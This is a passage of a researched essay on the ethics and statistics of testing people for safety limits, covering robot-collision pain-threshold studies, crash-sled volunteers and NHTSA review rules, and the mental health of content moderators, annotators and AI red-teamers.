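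Across 12,047 measurements, the researchers saw a few skin irritations or abrasions and 16 small bruises in ten people. The bruises were on the pelvis, upper leg or calf, and appeared only from the second round onwards. DGUV concluded that the thresholds are a safe limit for clamping healthy people at these sites. Its summaries do not name an ethics board that reviewed the work.

That conclusion is a little generous. In its own account of the limits, DGUV treats a minor haematoma as the onset of injury. By that definition, stopping at the first pain did not prevent injury in one volunteer in ten, though the injuries were slight. A single contact may well be safer than the study, because the bruises appeared only after repeated pressing.

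### The Magdeburg clamping and impact studies

The Fraunhofer IFF, a research institute in Magdeburg, began with a pilot study in which a weighted pendulum struck volunteers. Design World's *Collisions with Robots* (2014) reports that the researchers would stop when a volunteer reached the pain threshold or when swelling or bruising began. Otto von Guericke University's ethics commission approved the pilot.

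The institute then ran three larger studies between 2015 and 2019, with 112 volunteers and about 29,000 individual results. According to Behrens and Pliske, the team advertised in newspapers and on bulletin boards, and invited those who replied to meet a scientist and a physician. Candidates then had a week to sign up. Physicians examined those the team had selected and excluded anyone whose health might put them at risk or distort the results.

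To test clamping, a supervisor turned a hand crank that pushed a rod against the volunteer. The volunteer held a switch in its middle position to keep the rod engaged, and pushed the switch further when slight pain began, which made the rod recoil at once. To test impacts, the team used a pendulum weighing about 6 or 16 kilograms. The supervisor raised the speed after each blow until one caused slight pain and the volunteer said "stop".

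Both methods used the onset of pain as the stopping rule, but the rule gave volunteers less protection from impacts than from clamping. During clamping, the volunteer could end the exposure while the force was still rising. An impact was over before the volunteer could react, so saying "stop" prevented only the next blow. The size of each increase in speed therefore mattered a great deal. The Magdeburg pendulum allowed increases of about 0.01 metres per second (m/s), up to a maximum of 1.25 m/s. Volunteers also wore sleep masks and headphones playing nature sounds so that they would not tense their muscles before contact. This made the measurements more realistic, but volunteers had to rely on the supervisor's judgement about the next blow.

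Before the first study, physicians assessed the risk at each site on the body and recommended beginning with the arms and legs, which withstand force well. As within each test, the team increased severity in steps, moving on to the head and other parts of the body only after finding that the forces causing pain were well below those that could cause severe injury. The physicians ruled out the neck muscle because pressure on nearby nerves might make someone lose consciousness and fall.

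The team was less cautious about the order of the pendulums. To save time, it used the heavier one first and the lighter one at least three days later. The speed still rose gradually in the first session, but a board might reasonably have asked for the opposite order.

The university's ethics committee assessed the protocol, its later changes and the physicians' risk analysis, and gave approval in 2015, 2017 and 2019. The physicians worked for the same university and represented the institute at the committee's hearings. Such ties are common in university research, but they make it more important for committee members to judge the risk themselves. The institute insured the volunteers, and the insurer never had to pay a claim.

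The table gives some of the resulting limits. Each is the third quartile of the volunteers' pain thresholds, so three quarters of the thresholds fall below it. Force limits apply to blunt surfaces and pressure limits to smaller, harder ones.

| Body site | Clamping force (N) | Impact force (N) | Clamping pressure from Mainz, used in ISO/TS 15066 (N/cm²) | Clamping pressure from Magdeburg (N/cm²) |
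|---|---|---|---|---|
| Forehead | 100 | 130 | 130 | 110 |
| Chewing muscle | 50 | 70 | 110 | 30 |
| Abdomen | 60 | 80 | 140 | 40 |
| Forearm muscle | 100 | 170 | 190 | 60 |
| Palm (dominant hand) | 190 | 480 | 260 | 70 |
| Thigh | 160 | 220 | 250 | 80 |
| Pelvic bone | 100 | 150 | 210 | 240 |

These results cast doubt on two parts of ISO/TS 15066. The specification allows at least twice as much force in an impact as in clamping. In Magdeburg, the ratio of impact force to clamping force was below two at 17 of the 28 body sites tested, including the abdomen (1.3) and the thigh (1.4). At the fingers it was between 2.4 and 2.8. Doubling the clamping limit therefore sets the impact limit too high for some parts of the body and too low for others.

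The Mainz pressure thresholds are also in doubt. In Magdeburg, eleven volunteers took the Mainz clamping test with the same type of algometer. Their force thresholds were fairly close to those from Mainz, but their pressure thresholds were much lower at most sites, especially where soft tissue covers the bone. Behrens and Pliske do not believe that the Mainz pressures represent people's actual pain thresholds, and say that a 2019 South Korean study supports their view. Because the forces roughly agree, a difference in how the teams measured or analysed pressure is a more likely explanation than the small sample. In 2019, Behrens and Pliske recommended replacing the Mainz figures, but ISO kept them in 2025.

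### The South Korean trials

Researchers at Kyung Hee University built a faster pendulum. *Evaluation of force pain thresholds to ensure collision safety in worker-robot collaborative operations* describes how they used it to strike 37 men aged 19 to 32 on the upper arm and thigh. They had hoped to include women, but too few applied. In an earlier short paper on the trial, Han, Lim and colleagues list the forehead as a third site.

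The blows began at 0.8 m/s and rose in steps of 0.1 m/s. The researchers stopped when a volunteer reported pain or had a sensation that lasted more than 15 minutes. The pendulum could reach 3.3 m/s, but they capped it at 2 m/s because of earlier results on minipig skin. The cap was a useful second stopping rule because it did not depend on the volunteer's judgement. However, the steps could have been finer in Magdeburg. If force rises in proportion to speed, going from 0.8 to 0.9 m/s increases the force by about 12%, so the last blow could exceed a volunteer's pain threshold by up to that much.

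The hospital's ethics board at first gave qualified approval, with comments on the exclusion criteria, the recruitment advertisements and the insurance. It approved the trial after the researchers changed the protocol. The researchers also barred students of mechanical engineering and medicine at their own university. They said this was to keep the results fair, but the ban also protected students who might have found it hard to refuse a teacher. Two volunteers' thighs reddened after blows from the wedge-shaped striker, but nobody had bruises.

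In a separate trial, reported in *Assessment of Pain Onset and Maximum Bearable Pain Thresholds in Physical Contact Situations* (2022), Han, Park and colleagues clamped 40 men aged 20 to 29 at 29 sites on the body. They recorded the force at which pain began, then kept increasing it until the volunteer could bear no more. The same hospital's board approved the trial. The researchers asked about remaining pain 24 to 48 hours later, and a specialist could provide treatment.

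The extra pain had a partly economic purpose, as Han and colleagues considered the existing limits restrictive enough to make robots inefficient. The trial resembles the pesticide studies because volunteers suffered for evidence that could loosen a safety limit. A looser limit might still be justified if pain begins at forces far below those that cause injury, but the fact that volunteers could bear the pain is poor evidence of that. Young men may try to appear tough, and a person's tolerance for pain does not show how much force the tissue can withstand. The checks for skin damage and lasting pain were more relevant to safety.

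### Who feels pain at the limit?

Pain thresholds differ from person to person, and Behrens and Pliske state that ISO/TS 15066 sets its limit at the third quartile. If a robot clamps people at exactly that limit, about three quarters of people like the volunteers will already feel pain, even though the specification is often described as keeping contact below the pain threshold.

In the Mainz study, more than half of the volunteers felt pain below the specification's limit at both the chewing muscle and the finger pad of the non-dominant hand. At the chewing muscle, the median pain threshold was 66 N/cm² and the 90th percentile was 182, while the limit is 110. At the finger pad, the median was 185 N/cm² and the 90th percentile was 341, while the limit is 270. The share who felt pain below the limit is probably higher among women, since men in the study had higher thresholds.

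The limit can still be reasonable, because the pain is slight at first and contact should happen only by accident. But sparing nine volunteers in ten from pain would require setting the limit at the 10th percentile of pain thresholds, which was 34 N/cm² at the chewing muscle and 84 N/cm² at the finger pad, both about 31% of the current limits. If the Magdeburg pressure measurements are right, contact at the current limits would hurt well over three quarters of people at many sites.

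### Turning a force into a speed

A robot's controller can limit speed before a collision more easily than it can limit force during one. Zanella and colleagues derive the speed limit from a simple model that treats the robot and the struck part of the body as two masses, m_robot and m_body, with a spring of stiffness k between them representing the soft tissue.

Before contact, only the robot is moving, at speed v. As the spring compresses, the robot slows down and the body part speeds up until both move at the same speed, which is when the compression and force are greatest. Conservation of momentum gives this common speed, and the kinetic energy transferred to the spring is ½μv², where μ = 1/(1/m_robot + 1/m_body). A spring of stiffness k under a force F stores energy F²/(2k). Setting the two equal gives v = F/√(μk).

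Suppose that a robot has 20 kg of moving parts and carries 5 kg. ISO/TS 15066 counts half the moving mass plus the load, which gives m_robot = 15 kg. It uses a person's full weight, 75 kg, when a robot strikes the thigh of someone who is standing. The mass that takes part in a blow to the abdomen can't exceed the weight of the whole body, so using 75 kg there gives a slightly cautious answer. Inmotion's *ISO/TS 15066 Body Region Force and Pressure Limits* puts the abdomen's stiffness at 10 N per millimetre, or 10,000 N per metre. With the Magdeburg impact limit of 80 N:

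μ = 1/(1/15 + 1/75) = 12.5 kg

v = 80/√(12.5 × 10,000) ≈ 0.23 m/s

That is far slower than walking pace. The specification's rule would instead double the Magdeburg clamping limit to 120 N, giving a speed of 0.34 m/s, about 50% faster than the impact tests support. A lighter robot, with an effective mass of 5 kg, could move at 0.37 m/s under the 80 N limit.

If the person is trapped and cannot recoil, m_body is effectively infinite and μ equals the robot's mass. The 60 N clamping limit then restricts the 15 kg robot to about 0.15 m/s at the abdomen. For a trapped head, with a limit of 100 N and a skull stiffness of 150 N per millimetre, the robot is restricted to only 0.07 m/s. Manufacturers have an interest in higher limits because these speeds are so low.

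The model treats tissue as a spring, though real tissue doesn't behave exactly like one, and it leaves out the robot's motors, which may keep pushing after contact. *Toward Trustworthy Physical AI for Human Interaction* (2026) therefore calls for predictions that include the robot's control system. Zanella and colleagues also warn that the specification's estimate of a robot's mass is too low for some arm positions, which makes the calculated speed too high.

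### What 100 volunteers can rule out

DGUV reported nothing worse than small bruises and skin damage among the 100 Mainz volunteers. The calculation used for the COVID-19 volunteers has a shortcut called the rule of three. If an event never occurs among n people, the upper 95% confidence limit on its risk is roughly 3/n.

With only 100 people tested, the Mainz study alone can't rule out a risk of serious injury of up to about 3% per person over the whole series of tests. Knowledge of the body suggests that the real risk was probably much lower, because severe injuries generally require far more force than slight pain does. To show from injury counts alone that the risk is below 1 in 10,000, a study would need about 30,000 volunteers, with no serious injuries among them.

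The rule assumes that observations are independent, so it should not be applied to the 12,047 measurements, because each volunteer contributed about 120 of them. Someone who bruises easily has the same skin and blood vessels in every test, and earlier presses may weaken the tissue before later ones. Treating the measurements as independent would therefore not justify lowering the upper limit to about 0.025% per measurement.

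If the 16 bruises had fallen at random among 100 equally vulnerable people, about 15 people would have been bruised. Only ten were, which suggests that some people were more vulnerable than others. A standard approximation adjusts for such differences by dividing the number of measurements by 1 + (m − 1)ρ, where m is the number of measurements per person and ρ is the correlation between results from the same person. With m = 120 and a correlation of 0.5, 12,000 measurements carry about as much information as 198 independent ones. With a correlation of 1, they carry only as much as 100, the number of people.

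### People and contacts outside the tests

The researchers selected only healthy adults for these tests. DGUV cautions that the Mainz results do not readily transfer to sick people. The Magdeburg team excluded anyone above working age, and the South Korean trials tested only young men. A force that caused these volunteers only slight pain may injure someone who bruises easily or has fragile bones. A person with reduced sensation might not feel pain in time to pull away.

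The head and neck are also poorly covered. The Magdeburg pendulum struck the forehead, temple and jaw of 20 people, but the 29 standard sites do not include the eyes, nose or throat. Since nobody could safely test the neck muscle, Behrens and Pliske estimated its limit by multiplying the chewing muscle's by 1.1. That was a sensible way to estimate a pain threshold, but it reveals little about the danger that led the physicians to exclude the neck. A knock that hardly hurts can also make someone fall. The South Korean volunteers rightly held on to a support when the pendulum hit their thighs, but as a result the findings don't cover falls.

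The Magdeburg tests also did not cover sharp contact, since their probes were either soft and blunt or had edges rounded to a radius of 2 millimetres. A screwdriver or a broken workpiece concentrates force on a much smaller area and can cut the skin. Researchers have begun to test sharp contact on pig tissue. *Energy-Based Injury Protection Database* (2026), for example, uses it to study shearing injuries to the hand.

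These gaps matter more as robots move into homes. ISO 10218 covers workplaces where the people near the robot are working adults, and BSI's edition explicitly excludes household products, healthcare and service robots that the public can approach. A company that applied the same limits to a humanoid robot for the home would be applying them to people whom neither the experiments nor the standard covered. *Toward Trustworthy Physical AI for Human Interaction* recommends that any safety claim specify the intended users, the task, the surroundings and the permitted kinds of contact, and calls for additional criteria for clamping and sharp tools.

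A designer can't set limits for children by repeating the Mainz study with them, because few ethics boards would let researchers hurt a child to set a limit for a household product. The designer would have to reduce the adult limits by some margin, as US pesticide law does with its extra factor of ten. The ISO limits include no such margin against pain, since most of the adults tested felt pain below them.

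## How were volunteers used in crash research, and who approved it?

Crash researchers began testing volunteers long before anyone tested human contact with robots, and they used far greater forces. They measure deceleration in g, which are multiples of the acceleration due to gravity. At 10 g, a harness must hold back a 75 kg person with a force equal to the weight of 750 kg. In the early programmes, the researcher who designed a test also largely decided who took part and when to stop.

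### Stapp and the rocket sled

John Stapp, a US Air Force doctor, wanted to know how much deceleration a properly harnessed pilot could survive. According to Time's 1955 profile *Medicine*, he first sent a rocket-powered sled down a track at Edwards Air Force Base 32 times with a dummy aboard. On one run the dummy broke its harness, went through an inch-thick wooden windshield and flew 710 feet, and Stapp concluded that he needed a stronger harness. On 10 December 1947 he rode the sled himself, with one rocket, at 90 miles per hour. The next day he used three rockets and went twice as fast.

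By May 1948 Stapp had made 16 rides and reached 35 g, nearly twice the 18 g that officials had thought a person could bear. According to the Stapp Association's *About John P. Stapp*, he faced backwards on these rides, a position that spreads the load across the seat.

Other men rode too, and volunteers had made 74 runs by June 1951, according to Popular Science's *John Paul Stapp, a Real Life Rocket (Sled) Man*. Stapp turned away thrill seekers and allowed no runs on Mondays or Fridays, when a man might be thinking about the weekend. He punished small lapses, such as forgetting a mouthpiece. While his team strapped a volunteer in, he chatted about jobs he wanted done later that day to make the ride feel routine. This may have calmed volunteers, but informed consent requires them to understand that such a ride is not routine. An officer who punishes small lapses also can't easily tell whether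 a man feels free to decline the next ride.

When one volunteer showed signs of shock after a 35 g run, Stapp repeated the run himself. He found that the man had failed to keep his head down and had lost his helmet. Stapp was heavily bruised and broke his wrist. This spared the next volunteer an unexplained danger, but a modern ethics board would probably have told him to investigate with a dummy first.

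On 10 December 1954 Stapp reached 632 miles per hour and stopped in 1.4 seconds. His average deceleration was about 21 g, and the broadcaster PBS gives the peak as 46.2 g. His eyes bled and he temporarily lost his sight. Popular Science also reports cracked ribs and two broken wrists, while the Stapp Association's biography mentions no injuries from any of his rides. The Air Force then barred him from further high-speed runs because it considered his life and work too valuable, a reason that would not have protected a volunteer it valued less.

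Other volunteers continued the tests. *Multiple G*, a NASA history, reports that a volunteer named Beeding reached 83 g in one run, suffered shock and minor injuries, and judged this to be about the limit of human tolerance. Stapp had meanwhile noticed that the Air Force was losing nearly as many men in car accidents as in plane crashes. He started a programme of car-crash tests, in which volunteers wearing safety belts withstood up to 28 g.

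### A professor and his students

Lawrence Patrick, a professor of biomechanics at Wayne State University in Detroit, tested himself and his students. Dummies could measure the force of a crash, but not how much force a person could tolerate. In an interview for Salon's *I was a human crash-test dummy* (1999), Patrick described about 400 sled rides between 1960 and 1975. He also let a 22-pound metal pendulum strike his chest and repeatedly drove his knee against a metal bar fitted with a force sensor. The only effect he reported was getting "a little sore".

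For a 1963 study of facial injuries, Patrick's team dropped a metal rod onto a young man's cheek. According to the published paper, as quoted by Salon, they waited several days for the swelling to go down, then continued the tests up to the greatest energy he could endure. In the Magdeburg robot pilot, by contrast, swelling was a reason to stop. Patrick's team increased the severity in steps, but the limit depended on the volunteer's willpower.

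That is a poor stopping rule for a student whose professor grades him and has himself taken hundreds of blows. Nothing in Patrick's account suggests that he pressured anyone, but a student could have felt pressure anyway. The South Korean robot researchers avoided this problem by excluding some of their own university's students.

### Sailors as full-time volunteers

Wayne State also worked with the Army and Navy on how sudden acceleration moves the head and neck, the subject of *Human Head and Neck Response to Impact Acceleration* (Ewing and Thomas, 1972). Channing Ewing became the first head of a Navy laboratory in New Orleans, founded in 1971 and later named the Naval Biodynamics Laboratory. Its volunteers felt the main shock at the start of a ride, when a gas-powered piston drove the sled forward. Belts held the torso but left the head and neck free to move.

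*Guidelines for Safe Human Experimental Exposure to Impact Acceleration*, by Weiss and Lustick, explained to the laboratory's review committee how the laboratory increased impact severity in careful steps. Before any impact, each volunteer moved his head as fast as he could to show how much motion his own muscles could produce. Most experiments then began at 3 g, which was within that range. New protocols rose by 1 g at a time, and the planned maximum was the lowest level that would provide the necessary data. Staff monitored signs such as heart rhythm and could stop before reaching that maximum.

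The limits depended on the direction and duration of the impact as well as on peak g. For a simulated frontal crash with a change in speed of 18 m/s (65 km/h), Weiss and Lustick recommended no more than 15.6 g for about a tenth of a second. For a sideways impact, they recommended limits of 7.2 g for 80 milliseconds or 11.3 g for 28 milliseconds.

The laboratory would not accept a serious risk of fractures, dislocations, slipped discs or any lasting loss of function. It did accept sore muscles, bruises, short headaches and a brief "mild concussion" of the kind seen in sport. Accepting concussion is hard to defend for men who rode repeatedly.

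Weiss and Lustick state that nobody suffered an injury at the most severe levels the laboratory had used. But they also report that several men fainted before or after a run, and that one man's heart stopped for 8 or 9 seconds because of the restraint, just before the sled moved. Another man had a sore neck for two weeks, one stretched the nerves running to his arm, one had pain in his pelvis, and one developed irregular heartbeats that can precede a dangerous rhythm. All recovered, though the laboratory removed three of the last four from the programme. Most people would count at least some of these as injuries, so their statement can be true only if those happened at lower levels or if Weiss and Lustick use "injury" to mean lasting harm.

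The sailors may also not have been entirely free to refuse. *1991 and 1992 Command History* (Rice, 1993) describes 21 posts for research volunteers, which the laboratory filled with junior sailors recruited from a training command in Florida. They normally stayed for 18 months and worked in the laboratory's departments between experiments. A committee reviewed every project, and the Navy's Surgeon General had the final say, so the researchers could not approve their own work. But the laboratory's executive officer chaired the committee, and he or she also supervised the departments where the volunteers worked and chaired the panel for the Sailor of the Quarter award.

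A sailor fresh from training who wanted to refuse a run might therefore have worried about offending people who controlled his work and prospects. He did at least have other duties to return to if he left the experiments. Current Defense Department rules address some of this pressure. According to guidance from Florida Atlantic University (2022), officers and senior non-commissioned officers must have a separate opportunity to take part. An independent ombudsman must also attend when researchers recruit from a unit. These measures help more at recruitment than when someone wants to leave a year later.

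According to the Naval Biodynamics Laboratory, the volunteers' data became the international standard for checking whether a crash-test dummy's head and neck move realistically. The Army still maintains and studies the data, according to USAARL's *Injury Biomechanics and Protection Group*. Reusing old measurements can spare new volunteers, but the impact subjects were all men. A dummy that matches them may not move as a woman or an older person would.

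### NHTSA Order 700-1

The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US agency that sets vehicle safety standards, introduced formal review of the volunteer studies it paid for. In August 1980 it issued Order 700-1 (NHTSA, 1980), which replaced a 1979 version and closely followed the federal health department's rules from the 1970s.

The order defined a "subject at risk" as anyone whom a study might expose to physical, psychological or social injury, if the study departed from accepted methods of meeting that person's needs or increased the ordinary risks of daily life. Those ordinary risks included the recognised risks of the person's job. This could weaken protection for people with dangerous jobs, because a test pilot would have to face more danger than an office worker before the study counted as adding risk.

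If a contractor wanted to test a new shoulder belt on volunteers, the NHTSA employee managing the contract would ask the agency's Human Use Review Panel whether the study put anyone at risk. If it did, the manager would write a risk-benefit analysis, and the panel would recommend approval, changes or rejection. The study then needed approval from both the Associate Administrator, a senior official, and the Chief Counsel, the agency's top lawyer. An ethics board also had to approve it before work began.

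This gave several people the power to stop a study, though most of them worked for the agency that wanted the results. The Chief Counsel had a different incentive, which was to avoid lawsuits. That could make the agency more cautious, but steps that limit its liability don't necessarily protect volunteers.

The order continued to apply once tests began. Contractors had to report any real or claimed injury immediately, as well as in monthly and final reports. The manager had to inform the panel of injuries and of unexpected results that changed the assessment of risk. Any protocol change that might affect risk needed fresh approval from both senior officials. The manager had to halt the project if further research became unnecessary or exposed people to more danger than expected.

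An appendix listed questions for the people planning or reviewing a study. They had to consider whether another method could provide the data, whether payment might lead someone in financial need to take undue risks, and whether the contractor could tell if volunteers understood the danger. Another question was whether tests would use a "stepped-severity" system, in which loads, speeds or doses rose gradually for each person. NHTSA did not require such a system or specify how large the steps should be, but because of the question, a contractor who planned to begin with a severe test had to explain why.

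### The harm of not running a study

The order also required the risk-benefit analysis to account for the harm that society might suffer if the study did not go ahead. Under the Common Rule, by contrast, ethics boards are not supposed to count long-range effects.

NHTSA had a good reason for its instruction. If engineers can't test a belt on consenting adults under medical supervision, drivers may become the first people to test it, without consent or a doctor nearby. The instruction could also protect volunteers, because little may be lost without the study. If engineers could reach the same design two months later using dummies, the harm of not running the study is a two-month delay, not every death the belt might prevent.

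But the instruction can make almost any risk look acceptable. If a better belt would save 1,000 lives a year and a study of 20 volunteers had a 1% chance of leading to it, the study's expected benefit would be 10 lives in the first year alone. On a simple count, that would outweigh a 40% risk of death for each volunteer, or eight expected deaths. The estimate of lives saved is also the easiest number to inflate, and the order had the person responsible for the programme make it. The calculation is safer if reviewers first limit the risk to each volunteer and consider the harm of delay only for studies within that limit.

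### What replaced the order

NHTSA replaced Order 700-1 with Order 700-5 on 8 November 2006 and still treated the new order as binding in December 2020. Order 700-5 covers research that NHTSA performs, funds or regulates, whether it involves living people, donated bodies or live animals. NHTSA's *Privacy Impact Assessment* (2020) includes the full text of the order.

The newer order relies mainly on ethics boards, which must approve the research and keep reviewing it, much as under the Common Rule. A senior official must notify the head of NHTSA in writing before approving the research. The order no longer includes the internal panel, the Chief Counsel's approval of each risky study, the instruction about harm to society or the question about stepped severity. An independent board is better placed to resist the agency's interests, but its members may know less about crashes than the old panel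 did.

The U.S. Department of Transportation's *Is research involving the use of human subjects allowed?* describes a similar requirement for the whole department in 49 CFR Part 11. These two requirements, like the Common Rule, do not apply to a consulting firm that pays for its own volunteer tests without federal involvement.

### Volunteer tests now

Crash researchers still use volunteers to study minor collisions and emergency manoeuvres. In a low-speed rear-impact test, they seat a volunteer in a car or on a sled, push the seat forward suddenly and record how the head moves. In braking and swerving tests, a volunteer typically rides as a belted passenger while a driver or machine performs the manoeuvre. Electrodes on the skin can show when the neck and back muscles tighten.

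People who know a jolt is coming may tense their muscles, which can affect the results. Researchers therefore often withhold its exact timing, much as the Magdeburg robot team used sleep masks and headphones. Volunteers can consent to this as long as the researchers explain the range of possible jolts and say that one may come without warning.

However, it is hard to surprise volunteers while raising the severity in steps, because after several mild jolts they know what to expect and may brace for the next. Researchers can instead give each person one mild jolt and raise the severity only for the next group, after checking the first group. This resembles the use of small groups in the COVID-19 trial, but it requires more volunteers. As with the robot pendulum, the main protection is a low limit on each jolt.

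NHTSA's own studies with volunteers at its Ohio test centre now focus on how people use driver-assistance technology. Most participants attend one session, in which they may drive an instrumented car or a simulator. If a study collects information from ten or more people, the agency must publish its procedures for public comment and get approval from the White House budget office. An independent commercial ethics board reviews the research, and both the board and the Chief Counsel approve the consent form.

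A 2021 review, *Is Acceleration a Valid Proxy for Injury Risk in Minimal Damage Traffic Crashes?*, describes a 2006 study in which Vijayakumar and colleagues put nine volunteers through bumper-car impacts. Their employer, Exponent, paid for the study and also provides analysis for insurers fighting injury claims. The impacts changed the car's speed by 2.4 to 3.7 miles per hour, and the volunteers' peak head acceleration ranged from 2.8 to 9.9 g. The researchers compared these figures with those from activities such as skipping rope and falling into a chair.

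An insurer can use such a comparison to argue that a minor crash could not have hurt someone. But two events with the same peak g may differ in direction, duration and how quickly the force rises, all of which Weiss and Lustick considered important. Nine people are also too few to reveal an uncommon injury. Even if all nine were unhurt, the injury risk for similar people could be as high as about 28%, by the calculation used for the COVID-19 volunteers. An ethics board could reasonably approve such a mild test, but its approval would not make the results strong evidence about an older driver with a previous neck injury.

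### Where injury begins

Designers of belts, seats and airbags need to know how the chance of injury rises with force. Volunteer tests can't show much of this relationship, because researchers try to stop before anyone is seriously injured. The tests can identify a force that people tolerate, but injuries may begin at a slightly higher force or at one several times higher.

The naval tests show how little a safe result may reveal about the force needed to cause serious injury. Seventeen men rode at 15.6 g in a simulated frontal crash. Suppose that 30 g would seriously injure half of all such men, and that 15.6 g would seriously injure 0.8%. All 17 would still escape serious injury about 87% of the time. If it instead took 60 g to seriously injure half, and the chance at 15.6 g were close to zero, all 17 would almost always escape. A safe result is likely in both cases, so it does little to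 show which is true.

Predictions of injury can be just as uncertain. In the laboratory's hardest frontal runs, the head's peak rotational acceleration averaged 1,800 radians per second squared. A model based on monkey experiments predicted a 50% chance of concussion at that level. Weiss and Lustick noted that nobody had validated the conversion from monkeys to people, and they thought Stapp's survival above 40 g showed that their limit was extremely cautious. His survival is weak support for that, because he was only one man and his eyes bled. Weiss and Lustick still decided not to go higher without convincing evidence from their own monkey experiments.

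Researchers usually use donated bodies, animals, computer models and accident records to find where injury begins. Patrick said his team used bodies to continue "up into the injury range". The results can differ greatly from those of volunteer tests. Weiss and Lustick list a shear force of 787 N as tolerable for a neck bending forward, based on tests on living people. In tests on donated bodies, the neck withstood 1,944 N without damage to bones or ligaments, but Weiss and Lustick warn that such tests do not rule out muscle damage at lower levels. A designer may reject a seat that would hurt nobody by treating 787 N as the point of injury, or approve one that strains people's necks by relying on 1,944 N.

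## What protects moderators, annotators and red-teamers from harmful material?

A worker who reads descriptions of abuse every day may be harmed without any single moment of injury, and the symptoms may outlast the job. In crash research, by contrast, an injury can usually be linked to a particular run of the sled. Much moderation, annotation and red-teaming takes place without ethics review, partly because someone who rates text may not count as a research subject. Workers therefore depend mainly on their employers for protection, and on the courts when employers fail to provide it.

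### Judging, labelling and provoking

Content moderators judge what users have posted. Much of it is spam, but they also see violence, hate speech and child sexual abuse. According to *Content Moderator Mental Health and Associations with Coping Styles* (Spence and DeMarco, 2025), moderators often have only 10 to 30 seconds for each decision and may make thousands in a shift. Annotators label existing posts or AI outputs, and even mild material can trouble them. *Fast, Accurate, and Healthier* (Das, Dang and Lease, 2020) mentions a project in which labelling news articles gave people nightmares.

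Unlike moderators, who succeed by removing disturbing material, red-teamers succeed by getting an AI system to produce more of it. *AI red-teaming is a sociotechnical challenge* (Gillespie, Shaw and colleagues, 2024) describes how a red-teamer may take on the role of a harasser, trafficker or terrorist, perhaps after studying how such people talk, and invent a way to make the system cooperate. The red-teamer then reads the output and judges how harmful it is.

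In *When Testing AI Tests Us*, Pendse, Meyerhoff and colleagues (2025) argue that red-teamers' active role can add guilt to distress. They draw on the idea of moral injury, the guilt and shame people may feel after doing, witnessing or failing to prevent something that violates their deepest moral beliefs. Unlike a moderator watching a video that somebody else made, a red-teamer who persuades a chatbot to write racist propaganda has helped to write it. Pendse and colleagues cite studies of US veterans in which those who had killed had more symptoms of post-traumatic stress disorder (PTSD) than others with similar exposure to violence.

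Pendse and colleagues cite a virtual-reality version of Stanley Milgram's obedience experiment as evidence that red-teaming can cause distress, even though red-teamers kill no one and know that they are talking to a machine. Participants in the experiment gave electric shocks to a computer-generated woman and showed physical signs of stress, although they knew she was not real. The reaction was weaker when she communicated only by text, the condition most like work with a chatbot. The experiment also measured stress during the task, so it is weak evidence of lasting guilt.

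Evidence from red-teamers themselves is limited. Gillespie and colleagues found little empirical research on the psychological effects of red-teaming. Pendse and colleagues rely heavily on interviews by Zhang and colleagues and a newspaper essay by two red-teamers. Those accounts describe guilt, nightmares, intrusive thoughts and poor sleep, and some people felt worse about themselves as they got better at the job. Such accounts can show that some red-teamers suffer, but not how many, or how they would have felt in another job. Red-teamers in an early project at the AI company Anthropic reported mostly positive feelings about their tasks.

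An experiment could help by randomly assigning people either to provoke an output or to read one that somebody else provoked. *The role of decision making in the negative impact of content moderation* (2026) reports three similar experiments on moderation, which tested whether deciding what to do with disturbing images made the experience worse than viewing them for another purpose. It did not, and on a few measures the people who made decisions fared better. If judging adds little harm, the case for treating red-teaming as a separate hazard depends on whether imagining and provoking outputs causes harm.

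### Surveys and diagnoses

Under the standard US psychiatric manual, repeated exposure to details of traumatic events can count towards a diagnosis of PTSD, but exposure through screens counts only if it is part of someone's work. This clearly covers a moderator who watches real killings. It is less clear whether it covers an unpaid red-teamer, or a paid one who reads about invented crimes.

*Measuring the Mental Health of Content Reviewers, a Systematic Review* (2025) found only a few recent studies that set out to measure or improve reviewers' wellbeing, and little agreement about what to measure. Most of the studies use questionnaires. A score above a cut-off suggests that someone may have a disorder, but a diagnosis requires a clinician to ask about the symptoms, their cause and their effect on the person's life. The table separates these kinds of evidence.

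| Study | Moderators | Recruitment | Questionnaire results | Diagnoses at interview |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Content moderator mental health, secondary trauma and wellbeing* | 188 | Professional networks, social media and word of mouth | 34.6% had moderate to severe distress | Not assessed |
| Spence and DeMarco | 160 | One company, about 80% of its moderators | 24.4% had moderate to severe distress | Not assessed |
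| Gauthier and colleagues, international sample | 166 | Emails to contractors' moderators in four countries | 25.9% passed the PTSD cut-off and 48.5% the depression cut-off | Not assessed |
| Gauthier and colleagues, US sample | 19 | Emails, social media and flyers | 26.3% passed the PTSD cut-off and 42.1% the depression cut-off | One had current PTSD and three had a current mood disorder |

The survey in the first row, by Spence and colleagues, found moderate to severe distress in 34.6% of the moderators who answered. Pendse and colleagues misquote this figure as 93.1%, which is the share who scored outside the healthy range, including people whose distress was low or mild. The correct figure is still high, but moderators who felt damaged by their work may have been more willing to answer, and nobody knows how many people saw the invitation and ignored it.

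Spence and DeMarco reduced this problem by surveying a single company that employed about 200 moderators. Distress was less common there, though the moderators surveyed were also younger, mostly male and mostly based in Asia. In both surveys, moderators who saw distressing material daily had more distress and secondary trauma (trauma symptoms caused by other people's suffering) than those who saw it less than once a month. But half of the 89 people who had moved into moderation from customer support said their wellbeing had improved.

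*I've Seen Enough* (Gauthier, Ali and colleagues, 2025) provides the best comparison between questionnaires and diagnoses. It covers interviews with 19 moderators and 26 people who did technical support or labelled data without expecting disturbing content. Five moderators scored above the questionnaire's cut-off for PTSD, but trained interviewers diagnosed current PTSD in only one. About 15% of the comparison workers also scored above it, and none had PTSD at interview. Questionnaires can therefore greatly overstate how many people have the disorder. The paper compares its questionnaire rates with population rates of at most 8.4%, but those come from diagnostic interviews, so the gap looks larger than it is.

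The interviews included too few people to establish the true rate either. One case among 19 is compatible with a true rate anywhere from well under 1% to about 26%. All three people with a current mood disorder were moderators, and Gauthier and colleagues describe moderators as about eight times as likely to have one. But if three cases were distributed at random among the 45 participants, all three would be moderators about 7% of the time.

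The study also found a large difference between moderators and comparison workers in interviewer-rated PTSD symptoms, but this partly reflects its design. Interviewers rated symptoms only for people with a qualifying traumatic exposure. Every moderator had such an exposure but only one comparison worker did, so the study seems to have scored the other 25 as zero.

A stronger finding is that 11 of the 19 moderators had suffered major depression at some time in their lives, compared with 7 of the 26 others. Nobody assessed the moderators before they took the job, so their depression may have started before it. Three months later, the groups no longer differed in current depression.

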